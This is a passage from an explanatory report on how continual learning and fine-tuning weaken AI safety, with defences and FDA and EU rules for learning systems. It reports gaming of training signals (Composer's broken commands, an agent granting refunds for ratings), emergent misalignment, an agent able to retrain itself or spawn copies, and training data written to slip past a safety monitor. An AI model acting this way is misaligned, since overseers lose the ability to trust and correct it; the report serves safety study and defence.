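Newer models have the same weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained two open models on 100 everyday examples. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 6.2% of the harmful requests in a standard test before the training and 75.4% afterwards. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. The training took only 25 gradient steps, which is five passes through the data at 20 examples per step.

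Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. After 256 added examples of refusals, the Llama model complied with none of the harmful requests, but training on the 100 everyday examples then raised its compliance rate to 85.7%, higher than without the added refusals. With about 10,000 added refusals, the rate still reached 59.6%. Guo and colleagues got somewhat better results by choosing the 100 everyday examples whose gradients least resembled those of openly harmful data. The original Llama model then complied with 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on a random 100.

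Part of the Llama result may reflect general damage to the model, since those 25 steps also cut its score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Such damage probably explains less of the Qwen result, because that model's score fell by less than five points. Training an adapter was much safer than training all the weights, at least at first. With an adapter, the Llama model complied with 2.4% of harmful requests after 100 examples, lower than before any training, but with 44.8% after 5,000. A brief update that the system soon discards is therefore probably less dangerous than one that accumulates. Model size may also matter, since Antonelli and colleagues found that updating on the request alone weakened refusals in several smaller models but barely changed them in two larger ones.

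Developers who check only the skill they were training for can easily miss a loss of safety. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant with three billion weights, trained on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions barely changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), even training on school mathematics weakened the refusals of two models, though less than training on harmful data did. Further training does not always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with the general models they came from. Several were less safe, but UltraMedical was consistently safer.

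The size of the loss also depends on chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on two sets of everyday instructions, and repeated each run with five random seeds. Harmful compliance rose in every case, but with the same data and settings and a different seed, one copy of the Llama model complied with 73% of the harmful requests and another with 82%. A developer who repeats a tested training run with a new seed therefore can't reuse the old test result.

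Fraser and colleagues also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. This did far less damage, and one pass through one of the two sets made the model slightly safer. Unfamiliar content seems to cause most of the harm, which is encouraging for methods such as TTRL, where a model learns from its own attempts.

### Two results on self-training and checkable rewards

A model that learns from its own work can still become less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself programming problems, tries to solve them, and learns from the results after a program checks the answers. They tested four Qwen2.5 models before and after this training, and all four became less safe on every test. On one general test, the share of harmful requests that the models handled safely fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage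 points. On a test of requests for malicious software, a coding model with seven billion weights refused 31.3% of requests before the training and 0.6% after it.

Shao and colleagues measured safety after every ten steps of a 200-step training run and found a gradual, steady decline, which a comparison with the previous version would miss. They also tested an agent that operates a computer and trains on its own failures. Its rate of unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% overall, and from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites. None of the Absolute Zero models was very safe to begin with. Even the best handled only 70.5% of the requests in the general test safely, so the results may exaggerate the risk for a model with thorough safety training.

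Checkable rewards have also produced the opposite result. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, with a reward only for correct answers. On five sets of unsafe prompts, the models were as safe as before or safer. A penalty in the training keeps the model close to its original version, and the best it can then do is

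p*(r) = p(r)e^(g(r)/β) / Z

Here r is a way of answering a prompt, p(r) is its original probability, and g(r) is its chance of earning the reward. β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training favours answers that earn the reward, so safety changes only if safe and unsafe answers earn it at different rates.

Suppose half of a model's answers to a prompt succeed, half are safe, and the two properties are unrelated. If training triples the weight of successful answers, the success rate rises from 50% to 75%. The safety rate stays at 50% because half of the successes and half of the failures are still safe. If instead 40% of the successes and 60% of the failures are safe, the same training lowers the safety rate from 50% to 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 60% = 45%.

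The proof treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so practice at mathematics can change how a model responds to a harmful request that never earned any reward. The proof therefore does not rule out what Shao and colleagues observed, and a checkable reward is evidently not enough by itself to keep a model safe. The studies by Shao and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues used different tasks, training settings and safety tests, so it is hard to tell which of these explains the disagreement.

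### Narrow training with broad effects

Some training makes models give harmful answers to innocent questions, whereas a model with weak refusals does harm mainly when someone asks it to. In a January 2026 *Nature* paper, Jan Betley and colleagues reported training GPT-4o only on code with security holes. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. CodeBot could come across similar data in its ordinary work, because users often accept insecure code if it runs.

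Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured the effect in eight open models, each trained separately on 13 sets of narrow data, such as insecure code or incorrect financial advice. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and left out test items on the same subject as the training. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r' the rate after, the shift is

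Δ = (r' − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, is 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, or a shift of 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models had the lowest shifts, but a larger model did not always shift less, since Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, had the second-highest shift. The Ministral model also lost nearly seven points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may simply be mistakes. The Qwen adapter changed the attention tables in only 16 of the model's 64 layers, so the training may have had little effect.

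Nearly every set of bad data had a harmless counterpart with the same prompts and good answers, and training on these counterparts produced average shifts near zero. This seems to conflict with the collapse of refusals after 100 everyday examples, but Domingues and colleagues trained adapters, with a low learning rate and a single pass through the data. Guo and colleagues also found little early damage with adapters. Gentle training on good data may be fairly safe, but an operator whose system learns from live users cannot be sure of getting good data.

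A short test after each update would not always reveal the problem. Most studies of emergent misalignment use the same eight questions. The models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on those questions, meaning they gave no misaligned answers, but the longer test found a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Training on one set of flawed mathematics also produced a score of 0.00, but the longer test found a shift of 0.31 in deception.

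### How a learning system's values might change

These experiments measure behaviour, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that continual learning could also change a system's goals, and describes three ways this might happen.

The simplest problem is that developers lose control over what the system learns. In ordinary training, they can remove exercises that reward bad conduct and add examples of good conduct. A deployed system learns from its job, which nobody chose for its effect on the system's character. The essay compares this to how work changes people. Those who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time, and those who negotiate for a living often get better at manipulating others.

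When Jackson and colleagues trained Composer on live use, it learned to avoid a bad score by issuing broken commands. This is some evidence for this part of the argument, but learning a trick in one product is a much smaller change than acquiring a new set of values.

The essay's second mechanism is reflection. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, uses "value systematization" to mean an agent coming to see its values as special cases of a simpler one. For instance, someone with ordinary moral views may become a utilitarian and care mainly about total welfare. An AI might reflect like this because its goals conflict, because its instructions don't cover a new situation, or because its developers encourage it. In its constitution for the Claude models, for example, Anthropic invites them to reflect on their values and report any disagreement. A change in the AI's concepts could have the same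 effect. An AI that valued conscious welfare might conclude that consciousness does not exist, much as the diamond-making AI might stop representing carbon atoms. A frozen model can reflect too, but its conclusions are lost when the conversation ends unless something saves them. A learning system could carry them into every later task.

This argument rests on examples from philosophy. The essay reports no experiment in which a model's values changed this way, and it acknowledges that several other researchers disagree about what would trigger such a change. Arbital's argument that a capable AI would protect its goals, as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, seems to suggest the opposite, but it applies only when the AI recognises that it is about to change its goals. People persuaded by an argument usually think they have discovered what was right all along.

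Finally, if copies share a memory or a stream of weight updates, whatever one of them concludes can reach the rest. The essay cites Alex Mallen's argument that some values would spread more readily than others, because a copy that cares about long-term influence has a reason to shape what later copies learn, while a copy that cares only about its current task does not. In the nearest real case, chatbot personas urged users to post prompts online so that other people could bring up the same persona. Irregular's coding agent changed every service that ran on its model without needing people to spread anything, although that experiment spread a skill and its side effects, not a goal.

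All three mechanisms would act after the developers' safety work is finished. At present that work comes last, so nothing the model learns later can undo it. Developers can also leave dangerous subjects out of the original training data, but this helps less if a system can study them after release. Testing also becomes harder, because evaluators can invent months of memories for a system but would struggle to reproduce the chains of events that real work produces.

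### Faster correction

Fast updates also let developers correct faults quickly. Today they often respond to a fault by adding an instruction to the prompt. With continual learning, they could retrain the system on the situation it handled badly.

Refusals can be easy to restore. After the 100 everyday examples had weakened them, Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring harmful compliance down to 0%. After 5,000 everyday examples, 50 were enough. The models had apparently kept the ability to recognise harmful requests. For the Llama model with about 10,000 added refusals, making each answer begin with words such as "I'm sorry" cut compliance from 59.6% to 2.1%. However, the researchers looked for side effects with exam-style tests, which would not show whether a repaired model also refuses harmless requests. Shao and colleagues had less success with safety training after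 Absolute Zero. It raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%.

OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because flattery turns up in ordinary conversations. Weaker refusals can go unnoticed, since most people never make a harmful request. OpenAI also fixed the flattery without further learning. It changed the system prompt on the Sunday night and on the Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because it had a recent version to restore. In a system that learns all the time, restoring an earlier version also discards everything useful the system has learned since.

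Developers could instead repeat some safety training as the system learns. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a small amount of character training, which aims to give a model stable values, before each daily release. The essay expresses cautious optimism that this would make a model's character harder to override, but it cites no test of the idea and notes that a method good at teaching new skills may not be equally good at teaching values. Extra refusals gave poor protection in the experiments by Guo and colleagues, but this is not strong evidence against the idea, because that training happened only once, before the everyday examples.

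According to the essay, all these risks are much more severe when updates are unbounded and opaque. Bounded updates keep the system close to its tested checkpoint, and people can inspect readable ones. Written notes are usually both bounded and readable, but they can also weaken refusals. Shao and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder, a frozen model with 480 billion weights, strategies it had distilled from its own earlier programming work. Its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In another experiment, a customer service agent with a memory of past cases behaved safely for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings.

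Notes are also easier to copy than weights, and the essay warns that an agent could start new copies of itself from a few text files. But the researchers could find the refund in the agent's logs and see what had gone wrong. Telling Qwen3-Coder to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate to 66.9%. Its weights had never changed, so deleting the notes would return the rate to 99.4%.

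## Technical limits on updating

Reloading the tested checkpoint after every task undoes any harmful changes to the weights, much as deleting bad notes stops them from affecting a frozen model. But training can still weaken the model's refusals during a task, and reloading doesn't remove files or outputs the model has already produced.

Keeping tasks short may matter as much as resetting the weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) models training on harmless data, assuming that safety depends on a few sensitive directions in the space of weights and that the first training steps avoid them. But the gradient changes as the weights move, which bends the path towards those directions. Under these assumptions, the distance moved in the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time, and the harm grows with the square of that distance, so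 a run ten times as long would do 10,000 times the harm. The result applies only early in training, and the fourth power may not hold in practice. Shao and colleagues saw refusals decline steadily during Absolute Zero training, without this acceleration.

### Confining the change

An adapter makes resetting easy and leaves the main weights unchanged. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests a similar division between stable components, which would hold a system's safety behaviour, and plastic ones, which would learn. But both parts contribute to every output. An adapter's size limits how many independent changes training can make to a weight matrix, but not how large those changes are or what they do. Replacing a weight matrix W with W − αuuᵀW changes it by the product of one column and one row, so the edit fits in the smallest possible adapter, and such an edit can remove a model's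 refusals.

Adapters also failed to protect safety in ordinary training. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on four harmless subjects in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 2.1% of a standard set of harmful requests, and Llama 3.1 8B to 3.2%. Across the stages of training, those rates averaged 36.7% and 44.2%.

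Engineers can also block only the weight changes that would alter the model's responses to harmful prompts. They record the input vectors x that these prompts produce at a weight table W, and permit a change ΔW only if ΔWx = 0 for every recorded x. In the earlier two-weight network, protecting the input (1, 0) lets training change only w₂, so the weights end at (1, 2) and the network gets both tasks right.

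In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a restriction of this kind but argue that it is not enough. If training changes an earlier layer, the protected table receives a different vector and can produce a different output. They therefore add a penalty for changes in the internal features that accompany refusals. Across four models, the combination produced less harmful output than the other defences they tried. The method still depends on having a representative sample of harmful prompts, since a new kind of request may produce a vector that was not recorded.

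### The arithmetic of caps

A cap limits how far the weights may move. The distance between two versions of a model is usually the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their weights.

Limiting the size of each update does not limit the total change in the weights. If the limit is a distance of 0.01, a thousand updates of that size in the same direction move the weights 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. If the directions are random, the total is about √1,000 × 0.01 ≈ 0.32, because with billions of weights, two random directions are almost exactly at right angles, so the squares of the distances add up by Pythagoras's theorem. In both cases the total keeps growing as the updates continue.

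*Train longer, generalize better* (2017) gives the same square-root rule for a random walk on a flat loss, and argues that weights spread out even more slowly in real training. But weights move far less randomly in training with rewards. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's path during reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, over 70% of the weights scored above 0.7. In ordinary training on example answers, scores clustered around 0.4, which is roughly the average for a random walk.

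The movement may slow later. In *PRISM* (2026), one model's attention layers had covered 80% of their final distance by step 400 of 960. This is compatible with the straight-line result, because a path that gradually flattens can still fit a line quite well. For a system that learns from rewards, then, the total of 10 is a more realistic figure than 0.32, at least early on.

A cap on distance from the tested checkpoint limits the total change. If the cap is 0.5, updates of size 0.01 reach it after 50 steps when they all point in the same direction, and after about 2,500 when their directions are random. After that, the system can keep learning only within the boundary, which may mean undoing some of what it learned before. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a bound on drift that triggers new tests when the system exceeds it. If the operator then adopts the retested version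 as the new checkpoint, drift is measured from zero again, and twenty rounds of 0.5 can add up to 10. Preventing this requires a second cap, measured from the original checkpoint.

### Distance in weights and change in behaviour

Even a firm cap on how far the weights can move is a poor limit on behaviour. For the input (1, 0), the two-weight network gives the same output however far w₂ moves, but a change of 0.5 in w₁ changes the output by 0.5. Large networks show both effects. According to *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021), a network's weights keep moving after its performance has settled. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing 3% of a model's weights, chosen for their role in safety, made its safety collapse.

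The point at which weight changes become dangerous is also hard to find by trial. Bach and colleagues describe earlier work in which several models stayed safe under small random changes, but their safety collapsed abruptly beyond some distance. A cap set just below that distance might still be too loose, because training does not move the weights in a random direction, and safety may collapse much sooner in the direction it does move them.

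Comparing outputs is more informative. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the probabilities of a model's possible answers have changed:

KL = Σ p₀(y) ln(p₀(y) / p(y))

Here p₀(y) is the probability of answer y under the tested checkpoint, and p(y) is its probability now. The sum is zero only if the two versions give every answer the same probability.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared KL divergence with distance in weights as predictors of forgetting. They trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much of its ability to recognise clothes it lost. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58%. In language models, KL divergence explained 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence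 and forgetting. In one of its comparisons, a model trained on its own correct answers lost 34.6 points on other tasks, with a divergence of 39.3. When trained on supplied answers, the same model lost 28.9 points, although the divergence was larger, at 48.4.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence on the new task, which requires no old data. Checking safety also requires measuring divergence on harmful requests, because a coding assistant could answer every coding question as before and still have stopped refusing to write malware.

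KL divergence also treats all changes in wording alike. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and later only 80%. If we count just two answers, refusing and complying, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.04. Suppose instead that the model always refuses, but goes from using two polite phrases equally often to using one of them 90% of the time. The divergence is then 0.51, more than ten times as large, though the model is no less safe. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) reports a related failure, in which a single weak KL penalty spread over all tokens did not protect the few that carry safety behaviour. Its method puts a stronger penalty on those tokens and lets the others change more freely.

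An average can also hide damage on a small share of prompts. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) measure how much the loss on each safe answer rises during training. If it rises by 1 on ten prompts out of a hundred and stays the same on the rest, the average rise is only 0.1, but the safe answer has become about 2.7 times less likely on those ten prompts. They propose limiting the share of prompts whose loss rises by more than 0.1 to 5%, which this example would exceed. When a training step risks exceeding the limit, their method makes the smallest correction to the step that keeps the share within it.

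A hard count of prompts has no useful gradient, so the method replaces it with a smoother, stricter formula. With the settings used in the main experiments, this formula reduces to a cap of 0.005 on the average rise, with any improvement counted as zero. The method did better than existing defences even when half the training data was harmful, but these results are better evidence for a strict one-sided average than for counting prompts.

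### Choosing the training samples

Developers can also limit updates by filtering the training data. Bach and colleagues calculated the size of the gradient each training sample would produce, and found that the samples with the largest gradients did the most harm to safety. Their method drops samples with an unusually high or low loss, then keeps the 20% of the batch whose gradient sizes are closest to the median. It doesn't require examples of harmful requests, but training takes about 1.5 times as long.

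| Average rate of unsafe answers | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Medium gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Small gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Selecting samples with medium gradients did not lower average task performance for the two Qwen models and barely lowered it for Llama. Selecting samples with small gradients was even safer, but task scores were 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with medium gradients. Part of the benefit seems to come from training on less data, since random selection also helped.

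The samples that made the models less safe had harmless content, but most had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens. Because the models had learned to write at length, training them to answer in a word or two required a large change, which apparently also undid some of their safety training. Shrinking large gradients without removing the samples lowered Qwen2.5's rate only to 31.2%, so capping the size of each step would have left most of the problem unsolved. A KL penalty helped even less, leaving the rate at 33.5%.

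These results are encouraging, but they don't guarantee the outcome of any particular run. Qwen2.5's rate was still almost five times what it had been before training. Llama's rate varied greatly between stages, and it was only about 1% when the researchers taught the subjects in two other orders. The operator of a live service can't choose the order in which users bring problems. Filtering also tends to remove the examples that teach brief answers, which is a problem for anyone who wants a model to learn them.

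An operator also cannot rely on screening for harmful content. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude write training data that passed a safety monitor and still made a small model misaligned.

### Testing before adoption

An operator can let the system train freely but serve a new version only if it passes a set of tests. Passing is weak evidence about behavior the tests don't cover, as OpenAI found when GPT-4o began flattering users, and it becomes less informative each time the operator reuses the same tests.

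Suppose a new version must refuse at least 95 of a fixed set of 100 harmful requests before it goes into service. A version that refuses only 90% of such requests in general has about a 6% chance of passing by luck. If the operator trains another version after each failure, and every version has the same 90% refusal rate, the chance that at least one has passed is about 50% after 12 attempts and 95% after 50, even though the one that passes is no safer than those rejected.

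In a system that keeps learning, each accepted version is the starting point for the next update. Quirks that help on those 100 requests can therefore accumulate, while behaviour that the tests don't cover can drift. The operator's repeated choices of which version to accept are enough to cause this, even if the model never recognises a test or tries to pass it.

Using new questions for each test reduces the problem, but at Composer's pace of one version every five hours, 100 new questions per test would come to about 175,000 a year. Another option is to keep some questions secret and use them rarely, as a check on the regular tests. Fan and colleagues' reserved problems served a similar purpose, though their paired test covered only mathematics.

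Optimising for tests can also produce real improvement, provided the tests are varied enough. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise training methods to improve several safety benchmarks at once. Across ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, the best methods reduced the failure they targeted, and the gains generalised. Anthropic cautions that such evaluations only approximate misalignment in real use. The main question for a system that never stops training is whether the gains last through extensive further training, which Anthropic notes the researchers did not test.

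The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that evaluators will eventually examine a network's internal features as well as its answers. If they knew which 50 or so features produce refusals, they could check after every batch of updates whether those features were intact, and perhaps catch a change before it affected the answers. Current methods mostly describe a fixed network, and evaluators do not yet have mature tools for tracking features as the weights change.

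### Logs and rollback

Tests will miss some faults, so an operator also needs to be able to return to an earlier version of the model. Saving every version lets the operator restore any of them exactly, and the storage is cheap. An eight-billion-weight model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving a copy every five hours for a year would take about 28 terabytes. A log of the data, settings and random seeds behind each update helps to find where a fault came from.

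Removing one bad update from the middle of the series is much harder. In the one-weight network, the first step raised the weight from 1 to 1.4, and the second, on the same example, raised it to 1.48. If the first step turns out to be a mistake, subtracting its 0.4 leaves 1.08. But if the system had taken only the second step, the weight would have gone from 1 to 1.4. Subtraction does not recreate the model that would have existed without the mistake, because each update depends on the weights left by those before it.

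An operator can reverse a bad update by returning to the last good version and repeating the later updates without the bad data. This works if the update log is complete, but it produces a new model that nobody has tested. It also requires keeping users' conversations, which some users may want deleted. Restoring the weights doesn't undo what the faulty version did in the meantime, such as code it wrote or refunds it granted.

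### Write access

All of these measures depend on the system being unable to bypass them. The obvious precaution is to give the program that runs the model read-only access to the weights, and to let only a separate training service change them. Irregular's coding agent could then have proposed retraining its model, but could not have deployed the result.

Even if the operator blocks changes to the official copy, an agent that can read its weights and has a computer to run them on could edit and run a private copy. The operator therefore has to control where models run as well as where the files are stored. For a very capable system, this is as much a computer security problem as a machine learning problem.

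Denying a model write access to its weights prevents it from updating itself but does not change ordinary continual learning. The model can still influence updates that others make. Composer's broken commands, for example, affected its training even though it had no access to its weights.

### Separating development from use

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) proposes a more thorough division. Advanced AI would consist of many services, each built for a kind of task, and a separate set of services would develop them. The system in use would stay fixed while a supervised process built its successor.

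A translation service needs broad knowledge of the world to translate well, but it does not need the equipment for training translation systems. Its developers can collect experience from every copy in use, train a new version with far more computing power than any single translation requires, and test it at length before release. Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars, whose developers can learn from millions of miles of driving a day without any car changing its own software on the road. Pooling experience can teach a system more than one copy would learn alone.

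This arrangement makes the other limits easier to apply. Developers can filter the data, compare each candidate with the original checkpoint and test for as long as they need, because the old version stays in service. Regulators can examine a specific version or approve a planned change. But the arrangement guarantees only that the served system stays fixed between releases. If developers approve each successor after a hasty test, its users are little better off than CodeBot's. Composer already follows this pattern, but its five-hour cycle leaves little time for the extensive testing Drexler has in mind.

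Drexler does not expect the division to slow AI progress much. AI services could automate more and more of AI research, so the technology as a whole would improve itself even though no deployed system did. He argues that this basic research could run fast with relatively little human guidance, while applications would need close management. This assumes a lot if the research services are very capable, and Drexler acknowledges that such services could help people build dangerous agents.

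This design is harder to apply to tasks that require learning along the way. A system working on a cure for cancer might spend months on experiments whose results it cannot absorb through notes alone. Under Drexler's division, it could send those results to a development service, pause, and let a tested successor continue the project. Each update might take a week, which would be a modest delay for a project that needs a new version every few months but would make the approach impractical for one that needs a new version every day.

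## How the law treats products that keep learning

Medical device law already separates development from use, roughly as Drexler proposes. A company builds a device for a stated purpose, a regulator examines it, and the company usually must return to the regulator before making a significant change. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), regulators evaluate a device at one point in time and expect it to stay largely the same afterwards. Because a device that learns from its patients keeps changing, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been working on rules for such devices since 2019.

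### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* (2019) calls an algorithm locked if it gives the same result each time it gets the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same input can produce different outputs before and after an update. The one-weight network did this when its output for the input 5 changed from 5 to 7.

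This definition depends on outputs, not weights, so it classifies some systems oddly. The puzzle solver that Akyürek and colleagues built trains a new adapter for each puzzle and then discards it. With the same random choices, it gives the same answer to a puzzle no matter how many others it has solved in between. It would therefore count as locked, although its weights change during every task. A customer service agent with frozen weights and a growing memory of past cases would count as adaptive, unless the memory is treated as part of the input. The FDA was thinking of simpler software, such as look-up tables and classifiers. Still, it is sensible for a regulator to focus on outputs, since they are what affects patients.

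The FDA's later guidance instead distinguishes changes that software puts into effect automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning, from changes that involve a person acting, reviewing or deciding. The guidance covers both. In it, the FDA also asks companies how often a device will change, and whether every copy will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital or patient.

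### Approving changes in advance

Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with a device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without applying again, as long as the device keeps its intended use. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024) sets out the three parts such a plan should contain, and the current version (2025) keeps them. The guidance is not binding, but a company that departs from an authorised plan may be selling its device illegally, and the FDA can have the device seized.

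One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care monitor that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms.

The first part of the plan, the description of modifications, lists the intended changes. For the monitor, the manufacturer will retrain the model on more data to make false alarms significantly rarer. The monitor's sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. The FDA recommends listing only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. It also suggests limiting how much automatic updates can change the device.

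The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. Developers must not have access to the test data while they work on the model. The company should compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, so that small losses in performance cannot add up unnoticed. If a version fails its test because of the change itself, the company records the failure and does not release that version.

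Finally, in the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others. For example, a monitor that sounds fewer alarms might miss more patients of a kind that is rare in the test data. The company would have to explain how its tests guard against this.

In the FDA's example, a retrained monitor that meets these conditions can go into use without a new application. But the FDA also imagines a retrained model that turns out to predict instability before it begins. To advertise this ability, the manufacturer must apply again, because the plan did not mention the ability or include a method for testing it.

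This comes close to a rule against unplanned capabilities, but it works only if somebody notices the new ability. The planned tests measure false alarms and sensitivity, so they would not reveal it. CodeBot's growing skill at exploiting security holes could go unnoticed under a similar plan if the tests measured only how well it wrote ordinary code.

### An authorised update

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, has such a plan. It analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scan. The second adds a network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air the patient can blow out after a deep breath. If that measurement is missing, the system uses the first version.

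In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026), Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom work for IMVARIA, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. The first version detected the disease in 34 of the 83 patients who had it, and the second detected it in 37. The first correctly cleared 188 of the other 217 patients, and the second cleared 191.

The plan required evidence that the new version was no more than 10 percentage points worse on either measure. Sensitivity rose by an estimated 3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 9.1. Even the lower bound is well within the limit, so the update passed. But the interval includes zero, so the test doesn't show that the new version is better.

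The limit is also rather loose. The first version's sensitivity was only 41%, so a 10-point loss would mean missing about a quarter of the cases it used to catch. However, the plan also required the new version to meet the overall sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original device.

### Few plans, and probably no continuous learners

Most AI devices have no such plan. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had one, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration in 2024* found plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The rates may differ because the two studies selected devices or identified plans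 differently.

Dabek and colleagues call the low number a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers are still unidentified. One barrier may be that companies find it hard to predict which changes they will want.

Probably none of the AI devices the FDA has authorised learns continuously in use, although no public count confirms this. In 2019 the FDA described the AI software it had authorised as typically locked. In December 2024 the trade publication Healthcare Dive said the same of devices on the market. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, still call marketed devices "generally locked", which leaves room for exceptions. The FDA is willing to consider plans with automatic updates, but in all six of its hypothetical examples the manufacturer makes the change. US law therefore offers a route to market for a device that keeps learning, but there is little sign that anyone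 has used it.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act covers more than medicine. Its strictest requirements for products on the market apply to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices as well as systems that decide which emergency calls to answer first. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. An outside body carries out the assessment for many products. A later substantial modification requires a new assessment.

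Article 43(4) says that a change to a system that keeps learning after it goes on sale is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plan, but Afdideh and colleagues find that no EU instrument yet provides an equivalent procedure, and that it remains unclear which other changes are substantial. A medical device must also satisfy the EU's separate Medical Devices Regulation, so a change that is exempt under the AI Act may still need review.

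Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Suppose a hospital's system selects patients to be tested for a disease. Two groups of 100 patients each include 10 who have it. The system sends 80 people from the first group for testing but only 40 from the second, chosen at random within each group. On average, doctors will find eight cases in the first group and four in the second. If the system learns from recorded diagnoses, it will estimate that the disease is half as common in the second group, and may send even fewer of its members for testing next time.

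Providers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and address any loops that remain. The Act doesn't prescribe a method. In this example, the hospital could test a small random sample from both groups, whatever the system recommends, and use the results to correct it.

The rules for medical devices may still change, because an amendment to the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where other product laws give equivalent protection (Khan and Saeed, 2026, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*). Khan and Saeed also point out that if a company builds a medical assistant on another firm's general-purpose model, and that firm retrains the model, the assistant's advice may change without any action by the hospital that uses it. The assistant's seller is responsible for it under the Act, but may have no contractual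 means of getting the information it needs from the model's developer.

### Deciding which versions to release

Neither the FDA nor the EU sets a general numerical limit on how much worse an updated system may perform. To show how a manufacturer might set its own limits, Afdideh and colleagues built software that determines whether to release each new version. They tested it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and retrained the model repeatedly as new data arrived.

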